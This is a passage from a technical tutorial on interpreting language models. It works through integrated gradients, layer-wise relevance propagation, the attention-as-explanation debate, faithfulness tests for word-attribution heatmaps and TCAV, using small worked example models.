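| Integrated gradients, baseline "good" | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline "not" | −1 | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 for every word | −0.25 | −0.75 | +1 | 0 |

In the second row, all three inputs equal α along the line. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The sum is 1, which equals f(x) − f(0), as completeness requires.

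Gradient times input and integrated gradients give "good" and "not" different scores because they treat the product −2gn differently, though both computations are correct. Deleting either word removes the whole product, so gradient times input assigns the full −2 to each word, and its scores add up to −1 although the model's score is 1. Integrated gradients assigns −1 to each word instead. "Good" also contributes +1 on its own, so its integrated gradients score is 0.

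Gradient times input gives the same scores as the LIME fit to single deletions, and integrated gradients from zero gives the same scores as the Shapley values. The scores match because model A is linear in each word when the others stay fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, using the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the entire line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

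The number of points matters even here. With m evenly spaced points ending at the input, "good" gets −1/m and "not" gets −1 − 1/m. Using one point is the same as taking gradient times input. With 20 points the sum of the scores is still off by 10%, and it takes 40 to reduce the error to 5%.

For model B, integrated gradients from zero gives 0, −1 and 0. The method always gives exactly zero to an input that the model ignores, whereas LIME's default settings gave "sponsored" a nonzero weight. Integrated gradients is therefore better than LIME at finding the shortcut in short texts. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The network used "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, which is reasonable, but it also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

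### What counts as an empty text?

The last four rows of the table describe the same model and review and differ only in the baseline. With "good" as the baseline, the map shows that "not good, sponsored" scores the same as "good" because "not" takes away 2 and "sponsored" adds it back. The final row shows what can happen when a placeholder isn't neutral for the model. If the placeholder already counts as half of "sponsored", the map shows only half of that word's effect.

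A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and zero is the shortest possible length. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input. No token has that embedding, and it never appeared in training.

The padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length, is a real token, but models normally ignore the positions it fills, so its embedding may mean very little. A mask token, which marks a hidden word, makes sense for BERT, but most text generators were not trained with one. The choice of baseline changes the distance from baseline to input and the points at which the program computes gradients. Switching baselines can therefore change the size, order and sign of the scores in a heatmap, even though the model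 stays the same.

Madsen and colleagues propose teaching the model a baseline during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which random tokens have been replaced with a mask, so it has a trained representation of a missing word. To score a token, they replace it with the mask and record how much the output's logit drops. This measures the effect of deleting the token rather than a gradient, and it avoids inputs unlike the model's training data. But it doesn't help explain existing models trained without masks.

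### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the layers to the words. Its conservation rule keeps the total the same at every layer. The basic version divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. A word's LRP score therefore measures how much of the output score it receives under a particular sharing rule.

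In model A, the output of 1 splits into −1 for h1 and +2 for h2, and "sponsored" gets all of the +2. The −1 is harder to divide because h1 contains a product, and the basic rule covers only sums. If we split the product's −2 evenly, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1, as with integrated gradients. If we assign all of it to "not", because "not" reverses the meaning of "good", then "good" gets +1 and "not" gets −2. Many readers would find that map the most natural of all, and its scores still add up to the output. Transformers have the same problem because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the text.

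LRP scores also depend on how engineers build a function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. If constants receive no share, proportional sharing gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The proportional scores differ only because a constant has moved, which is hardly a difference in reasoning, although a method that responds to a network's construction might otherwise be useful to someone who wants to know how it works inside.

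### Does attention explain anything?

At each position, an attention layer computes a weight λᵢ for every token it can read. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then mixes the tokens' value vectors vᵢ, which carry their content, in these proportions:

o = Σ λᵢvᵢ

A language model computes attention weights as part of every prediction, so they can be plotted as a heatmap over the words without extra computation. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether these weights explain the model's predictions.

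*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights are faithful, they should broadly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace mostly tested BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included sentiment, news topics, medical records and question answering.

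For the first check, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. Average values ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTMs, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that processed each word separately. They suspect the gap arises because the BiLSTM mixes information across words. Before attention is applied, the activation at the position of "waste" already contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight there isn't necessarily a high weight for the word itself. The same concern applies to every transformer layer after the first.

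For the second check, they shuffled the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. This often barely changed the output. They also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few words were decisive for positive cases and changing the attention did change the prediction.

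Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights, because it chose new weights for each text separately and no trained model had to produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When all words were given equal weight, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed its attention weights for that task, so shuffling them proves little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute there.

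They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention as far from the original as possible. This worked, although the attention differed less than in the text-by-text search. To test whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they gave both to a simple network that processed words one at a time and had to combine them in the proportions set by the weights.

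| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most on three of the four tasks and nearly tied on anaemia, so they clearly carry information about which words matter for the task. But a different network did the classifying, so this doesn't show that the original model used that information. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about looking for the one faithful account of a prediction in attention weights, and say that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether we want plausible explanations or faithful ones.

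Large language models have made the question harder because they have many layers, each with many attention heads, and someone has to choose which weights to display. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most earlier studies used classifiers. It proposes checking text generators more directly by redirecting a known share of the attention (16–24% in its experiments) and seeing whether the output changes in the expected direction.

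*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares raw attention from the last layer with gradient methods on Llama and Mistral models. The researchers blanked out tokens at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and measured the effect on the output. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, raw attention ranked first on average when high-scoring tokens were more likely to be kept, and a close second when they were more likely to be blanked out. On models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, several methods beat it when the researchers held the attention weights fixed during the test. Huang and Chan take this to mean that some words receive attention without having much effect on the output. That seems the safest reading of the debate, and it makes an attention map a reasonable guide to which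 words to test, but not a substitute for testing them.

### One map for every generated token

Every generated token has its own logit, so it needs its own map. Sundararajan and colleagues made such maps for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. The map for "und" mostly highlighted "and", and the map for "Morgen" mostly highlighted "morning". A 100-token answer to a 200-token prompt yields 100 maps, and the last one can cover 299 tokens, including 99 from the answer. Adding the maps together gives a summary but loses how the prompt influenced later answer tokens through earlier ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tries to keep that information.

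The heatmap also depends on which score it explains. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a word that raises the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" by 2 each doesn't favour either answer. The word will still stand out on a map of the "Negative" logit alone, but it would be blank on a map of the difference between the two logits.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, makes one map per generated token by combining attention with gradients. It corrects an obvious weakness of raw attention, which is that the weight λᵢ ignores what the value vector vᵢ contains and whether the output depends on it. For the next token's logit l, it works as follows in each chosen layer:

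1. Run the model and take the attention output o at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.
2. Compute w_c = ∂l/∂o_c for every entry c of o. This is how strongly the logit responds to that entry.
3. Score each token by Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c).

The method then combines the scores from the chosen layers and rescales them.

Suppose o has two entries and w = (2, −1). One token has λ = 1 and v = (0.2, 1), so its sum is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into a score of 0. Another token has λ = 0.5 and v = (1, 0), so it scores 1. Ranking by raw attention would put the first token higher, even though its content pushes the logit down.

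Huang and Chan justify the formula by treating the logit as a sum of contributions from all the attention layers plus the original embedding. This approximation leaves out what the MLPs add between attention layers. Softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to a few tokens, so Grad-ELLM replaces the real attention weights with the similarities that go into softmax, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Tokens that resemble a strongly attended one then show up too, but the map no longer uses the proportions in which the model mixed the tokens.

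ReLU sets every negative score to zero, so words that count against the generated token stay blank. If we applied it to model A's gradient-times-input map, only "sponsored" would keep its colour, and the map would show the shortcut without the criticism it overrides.

Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients. In one example, it highlighted the phrase "very little positive" in a negative review, where other methods tended to highlight "positive" or a word near it.

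The evidence that Grad-ELLM's maps are more faithful is weaker. When the test tended to remove high-scoring tokens, Grad-ELLM had the best average effect on both smaller models, at 0.919 and 0.520. The first average is high largely because of one dataset of yes/no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Its average over the other four datasets is about 0.55, slightly below raw attention at 0.57. On the second model, it led the next method by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each dataset and model, based on performance on the same kind of test, while they ran most competing methods with default settings. They used only 16 points per map for integrated gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. When the test tended to keep high-scoring tokens, no method was clearly best.

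### What a map can't display

A heatmap gives each word one colour, so it can't separately show an effect that depends on a pair of words. Suppose model C has the score f = −n + 2t, which ignores "good". For "not good, sponsored", integrated gradients from zero gives 0 for "good", −1 for "not" and +2 for "sponsored", the same values as for model A. But A reverses praise when "not" is present, while C subtracts a point for "not" regardless of the other words. On the review "good", A gives 1 and outputs "positive", while C gives 0 and outputs "negative". This difference can't be predicted from the two identical maps. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic of the network.

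Maps don't show the order of computation either. One strength of integrated gradients is that two networks that give the same output for every input always get the same map, but this also means the map can't show whether they compute that output by different steps. In the prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", both "mother" and the song title would probably be bright whether the model first identified Stevie Wonder or had memorised the answer. Attention and LRP use the network's internal steps, but compress them into one number per word.

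The colours also make it hard to see qualities spread over a whole text, such as politeness or sarcasm. If thirty words each add 0.1 to a score because they make a complaint sound polite, they add 3 in total. But a single word that adds 1 will be the brightest on the map, and the thirty pale words will look like background. A reader who notices them still has to guess what they have in common, because the map doesn't label them as polite.

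## How can we test whether word scores reflect the model?

We can check a heatmap for model A against the model's formula, but nobody has a readable formula for a large language model. Researchers instead change the text or the network and check whether the output or the heatmap changes as it should if the scores are right.

### Deleting words and keeping them

The most common tests remove or isolate the words that an explanation ranks highest. If x is the text and xₖ stands for its k top-scoring words, then

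comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without xₖ)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(xₖ alone)

DeYoung and colleagues proposed both measures in 2020, using the probability of the predicted class as f. Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness, because the model loses the words it relied on. They should also give sufficiency near zero, because those words alone should support the same prediction.

For "not good, sponsored", we can use model A's score as f, which is 1. "Sponsored" has the highest score in every signed map we computed from a zero baseline. Removing it lowers model A's score to −1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − (−1) = 2. Keeping only "sponsored" gives a score of 2, so sufficiency is 1 − 2 = −1. Sufficiency is negative because "sponsored" alone supports a positive verdict more strongly than the full phrase does.

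Deleting "good" raises the review's score from 1 to 2, although integrated gradients gives the word 0. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0 is the word's share when we divide the total score among the words, starting from an empty review. The rise of 1 is the effect of deleting only "good" from this review. If we use a map to predict the effect of deleting some words, the review's score should change by minus the sum of those words' scores. The table compares that prediction with what model A does.

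| Words deleted | Actual change | Forecast from integrated gradients | Forecast from gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| "not" | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| "sponsored" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| "good", "not" | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| "good", "sponsored" | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "not", "sponsored" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| all three | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of deleting words unless we delete both "good" and "not", because it counts their joint effect twice. Integrated gradients is correct for deleting both words but wrong if we delete only one of them. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on the properties one wants. That is fair for "good" and "not", but a heatmap that gave "sponsored" a score of 0 would be wrong about model A whichever properties one wanted.

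Comprehensiveness can't distinguish these two maps because it uses only the order of the words, and both maps rank "sponsored" first, "good" second and "not" last. The score does depend on how we treat negative values. If we rank by absolute value, "not" ties with "sponsored" under gradient times input, and deleting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of −2.

A faithful explanation can also get a low score. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "great" or "superb". If a review contains both words, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, although the classifier looks for both. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, found a related problem in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Neutral pairs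 had lower comprehensiveness than contradictions. They suspect that a neutral pair often stays neutral when it loses words, in which case even a perfect explanation would get a low score.

### Texts the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests, as with LIME, is that the model's output may change because the text is broken rather than because the word is missing. A developer could exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on altered copies than on real texts, which would cause explainers such as LIME to give misleading results.

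One reply is to replace all-or-nothing deletion with random masking. Huang and Chan describe a test by Zhao and Shan that treats each word's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. In the keeping test, a word with a score of 0.9 survives in 90% of the random copies. In the removal test, it disappears from 90% of them. The program sets the embedding of a masked word to zero and measures how far the probabilities for the next token move. The measure is the Hellinger distance D, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they no longer overlap at all. The results are

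Soft-NC = D(removal) / D(all words masked)

Soft-NS = max(0, D(all words masked) − D(keeping)) / D(all words masked)

NC stands for normalised comprehensiveness and NS for normalised sufficiency. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can raise its results just by giving words higher scores, because the keeping test then leaves more of the text in place. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, against 0.089 for integrated gradients, and beat every established method in the comparison.

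Their corrected versions, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, make all methods keep or remove the same expected share of words, π. The program raises every score to a power α and adjusts α until the average score equals π. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. This lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36 and keeps the scores in the same order. Huang and Chan repeated this for 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95, drew 15 random copies each time and summarised the results as the area under a curve.

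With this correction, random scores came last in the keeping test on both the Llama and the Mistral model, as they should. But in the removal test, they matched or beat some real methods. On one model, random scores averaged 0.779, ahead of raw attention (0.768) and two methods made for transformers. On the other, they tied with integrated gradients at 0.499, and on short sentences from film reviews they beat all eight real methods. We would expect this if removing almost any words damages a text so badly that the choice of words hardly matters. These results also make small leads in the removal test, such as those of Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, hard to interpret.

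In the keeping test on short review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when roughly 50% to 65% of the words remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that texts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural ones. Controlling the number of masked words makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't remove any such difference.

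Madsen and colleagues would change the model instead. They call scores faithful, for a chosen set of changes to the input, if they meet two conditions. The first, agreement, is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the actual change in the output's logit, Δ̂ is the change forecast from the scores and ξ is the error we are willing to tolerate. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the changed inputs.

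Model A shows why the set of changes matters. If we delete only single words, gradient times input meets the agreement condition with ξ = 0, while integrated gradients needs ξ = 1. If we allow all seven deletions in the table, integrated gradients still needs ξ = 1, but gradient times input needs ξ = 2.

Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues trained on masked texts, meets the validity condition. The share of masked tokens in training ranged from none to all, so even nearly empty texts resemble its training data. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But this training doesn't produce agreement for groups of words. If such a model combined "good" and "not" as model A does, masking them one at a time would still give the wrong forecast for masking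 both.

### Texts with a known answer

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) leaves sentences intact and joins several into a "mosaic". Half of the sentences belong to the class that the method has to explain, such as "negative", and the rest to other classes. The words that count for "negative" should be in the negative sentences, and the words that count against it should be in the others.

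The TextFocus score is the share of all attribution that has the expected sign for its sentence. For each sentence, the program adds up the positive and negative word scores separately and divides both sums by the sentence's length. Suppose the resulting totals are +3 and −1 for the negative sentences and +1 and −3 for the others. The +3 and the −3 have the expected sign, so the TextFocus score is 6/8, or 0.75. Random word scores give about 0.5.

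Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on versions of DistilBERT (a smaller model based on BERT) trained for three tasks. They used nearly 10,000 mosaics in total.

| Method | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

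DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the difference back to the words. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between baselines and the input. The plain gradient may have failed partly because Mariotti and colleagues averaged its entries to get one number per word. The sign of that average depends on how the embedding happens to encode the word, so the average has no clear meaning.

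The results are good evidence that integrated gradients and LIME find the right region of a text in these models, but weaker evidence about individual words, because a method can pick the right sentence and the wrong word in it. A mosaic is also an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews. Mariotti and colleagues checked one possible effect of this by repeating a sentence within a mosaic, and found that the ranking of its words stayed much the same in each position.

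The known answer also assumes that the model finds evidence for a label only in texts with that label. A larger version of model A might correctly classify a long negative review that contains "sponsored" because the criticism outweighs that word. A faithful map would still give "sponsored" a positive score, and TextFocus would count that as an error. Mariotti and colleagues list evidence shared between labels as a limitation of the test and suggest using low TextFocus scores to look for biases in the model.

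### Scrambling the network

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when we destroy what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two checks for image classifiers. In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images.

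Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks, and so did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map when every weight was random. Its maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a program that uses no model, draws very similar pictures.

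For text, the counterpart of an edge detector would be a program that highlights sentiment words from a dictionary. It would mark "good" in "not good, sponsored" for model A, model B and a network with random weights, and many readers would find the map sensible.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when they included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between input and baseline, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the network does. Similarly, in text, a word with an embedding far from the baseline may get a large score in almost any network. A heatmap that shows only absolute values would hide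 the signs, which do depend on training.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to randomised weights. For text, Mariotti and colleagues ran integrated gradients on 2,000 mosaics with a trained and a randomised DistilBERT. TextFocus scores averaged 0.91 for the trained model and 0.51 for the random one, so the method's success depended on what the model had learned.

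Failing such a check is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it proves little. A program that used the network's weights to generate random word scores would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did, even though none of its maps would explain anything.

### One map, two behaviours

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit on what users can infer from the scores of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems don't cover the LIME weights we computed earlier, because those weights don't add up to the model's score.

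Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. A user who ignores the model and guesses "raise" with probability p is right with probability p when the output rises and 1 − p when it falls, so the two chances add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based only on complete and linear scores is sure to do better than such guessing. They need two assumptions:

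1. The feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline has at least some values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
2. The kind of model in use is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose two models each take one numeric input x, with f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of f₁ is +1 and the slope of f₂ is −1, so increasing x slightly raises the output of f₁ and lowers that of f₂. The score measures the total change in output between the baseline and the input, so a user can't learn from it how a small change in the input would affect the output.

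The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A word has only two values, present or absent, but the identical maps for models A and C show the same problem. In "not good, sponsored", deleting "good" raises A's score by 1 but leaves C's unchanged, because C ignores the word. We can't tell which will happen from the score of 0 for "good".

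People do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit to patients' survival. The theorems show that this conclusion doesn't follow without further assumptions.

The result is about the worst case among all models of a given kind, so scores may still be informative for a particular trained model. TextFocus suggests that they often are for DistilBERT. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem isn't limited to contrived functions.

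Most attribution methods still describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient shows how the score responds to an extremely small change in the input, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even at that. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, many times. To find out whether a classifier uses "sponsored", we could add the word to a few hundred reviews that lack it and record each change in the score. Model A's score would rise by 2 every time, while model B's would never change. A heatmap is still useful for choosing which words to test.

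### Why studies rank the methods differently

Heyen and colleagues tested only LIME, on four versions of DeBERTaV3 with 22 to 304 million parameters, all small for 2024. They explained 100 texts from each of three datasets and measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's probability for its prediction falls when the top-scoring tokens are deleted (here the top 10%, 30% and 50%). Between the smallest and largest models, comprehensiveness rose from 0.785 to 0.823 and from 0.726 to 0.778 on two sets of sentence pairs, and from 0.304 to 0.391 on commonsense questions. The rise on the first dataset is about the size of the sampling error. The largest model was also more accurate on the commonsense questions, and if it was more confident too, its probabilities could fall further, which may explain some of the rise there.

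Heyen and colleagues also measured how much LIME's top words overlapped with words that people had marked as important. They divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap hardly changed with model size, going from 0.282 to 0.256 on one dataset and from 0.233 to 0.230 on another. They see this as a sign that LIME's explanations don't match how the models decide.

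The overlap between word scores and the words people mark measures plausibility, not whether the scores reflect the model. People mark the words that would convince them, as they did in the LIME-LLM comparison. Low agreement may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and the model relies on words people wouldn't.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compares six methods on five models with 14.5 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using film reviews and tweets. The table gives the results for film reviews on the largest model, a version of DeBERTa. Lower is better for robustness, and higher is better for the other three measures.

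| Method | Human agreement | Robustness | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.969 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.577 |
| SHAP | 0.663 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.545 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.650 | 0.037 | −0.975 | 0.364 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.301 | 0.980 | 0.394 |
| LRP | 0.198 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| Attention | 0.065 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.038 |

Mersha and colleagues conclude that LIME is the best method overall, but none of their four measures directly tests whether the highlighted words affect the prediction. Human agreement measures plausibility, using rankings by three machine learning experts for 100 texts per dataset. Robustness is the average change in the word scores after a small edit to the text. The formula doesn't rescale the scores, so methods that produce small scores have an advantage. Attention weights over a 300-token review average about 0.003, which may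 be why attention does best on this measure.

Consistency compares models that differ only in their random starting weights. It is high if the explanations for two models differ most on the texts where their attention weights differ most. An attention map gets a nearly perfect score because it is made from those same weights. Contrastivity measures how differently a method scores the words for two classes, whether or not the model treats those words differently.

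Mersha and colleagues found that LIME agreed with people more on the largest model than on the smallest, at 0.969 compared with 0.877 on film reviews. Heyen and colleagues found no such increase, but the two studies used different tasks and model families, and Mersha and colleagues measured agreement between rankings rather than overlap between sets. We can't tell from either result whether LIME becomes more faithful as models grow.

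*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and measures their faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. Complexity is low when a few words have most of the total score. In a test on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual relative of BERT, DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness, SHAP the best plausibility and integrated gradients the lowest complexity. Dhaini and colleagues advise choosing a method by the property that matters most for the task.

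DeepLIFT came first for faithfulness in EvalxNLP but was no better than chance in TextFocus. Both studies used film reviews, but the models and the tests differed. DeepLIFT's strongest results in EvalxNLP were on the soft tests, which did not include Huang and Chan's correction for the number of words kept, so its lead could partly reflect the size of its scores. TextFocus instead measures whether positive and negative scores fall in the right sentences.

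Settings can also decide how methods rank. For integrated gradients, Mariotti and colleagues tried five baselines and kept the best one, the placeholder for unknown words. They also added points along the path until the scores summed to within 1% of the correct total. Huang and Chan used a fixed 16 points, which doesn't guarantee that accuracy, and integrated gradients was rarely among the best methods in their tests.

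## How does TCAV test whether a model uses a named concept?

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is better suited than a heatmap to qualities spread over a whole text, such as politeness. A user collects examples of a concept, and TCAV estimates how often shifting the network's internal activations slightly towards that concept would raise the score of a class. Kim and colleagues used it to test whether stripes matter for an image classifier's "zebra" class.

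### From examples to a score

TCAV works on one layer of a trained network at a time.

1. The user collects examples of the concept and a set of random examples. Neither set has to come from the model's training data.
2. The network processes all the examples, and a program records the layer's activation for each one.
3. The program trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface. The vector that is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the concept examples is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
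4. For each input x of the class, the program computes how quickly the class's logit f would change if the layer's activation h moved along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of these inputs for which the logit would rise.

With v scaled to length 1, the rate of change in step 4 is

S(x) = lim(ε → 0) [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε = ∇f(h) · v

This is a directional derivative, and Kim and colleagues call it conceptual sensitivity. The score is then

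TCAV = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

A linear classifier finds some direction between any two groups, so even a meaningless concept gets a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. If s runs have a mean score T̄ and a standard deviation d,

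t = (T̄ − 0.5) / (d / √s)

If the scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, three runs give t = 1.7, which could easily be chance. Ten runs give t = 3.2, which is significant at the 5% level even after Kim and colleagues' correction for testing two hypotheses. In their zebra test, the concept "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed the t-test. With 500 runs and the same spread, an average of only 0.53 gives t = 3.4, so a concept can pass the test with an effect that is consistent but small.

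### Praise and sponsorship in models A and B

The simplest CAV is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the contrast examples. For sponsorship, we can use the reviews "sponsored", "good, sponsored" and "not good, sponsored", whose mean activation (h1, h2) is (0, 1). The same reviews without "sponsored" have a mean of (0, 0), so the CAV is (0, 1). Comparing reviews that say "good" with reviews that don't gives a second CAV, (1, 0), which we can call praise.

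Model A's score is h1 + 2h2, so its gradient at the hidden layer is (1, 2) for every review. Model B's gradient is (1, 0).

| Concept | CAV | S in A | TCAV score in A | S in B | TCAV score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sponsorship | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criticism | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The TCAV scores for sponsorship, 1.0 in model A and 0 in model B, show that model A uses the shortcut, but not how strongly. A step towards sponsorship raises model A's score twice as much as an equal step towards praise, but both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0 because TCAV counts only the sign of each effect. In model B, sponsorship and criticism both get 0, although sponsorship has no effect and criticism lowers the model's score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that TCAV doesn't distinguish negative sensitivity from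 zero sensitivity.

Every score in the table is 0 or 1. This happens whenever a single CAV is taken right before a linear output layer, however large or complex the rest of the network is. The gradient at that point is the same set of weights for every input, so S(x) is also the same for every input, and either all inputs count or none do. Many text classifiers end in a linear layer, so their scores at that point will also be 0 or 1.

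A TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1 only if the computation after the chosen layer is non-linear. If we treat model A's inputs (g, n, t) as a layer, a step towards "good" changes model A's score at a rate of 1 − 2n, which is positive without "not" and negative with it. Three of the five word combinations that model A labels positive lack "not", so "good" has a TCAV score of 0.6. At the hidden layer, praise has a TCAV score of 1.0 because h1 has already combined "good" with "not".

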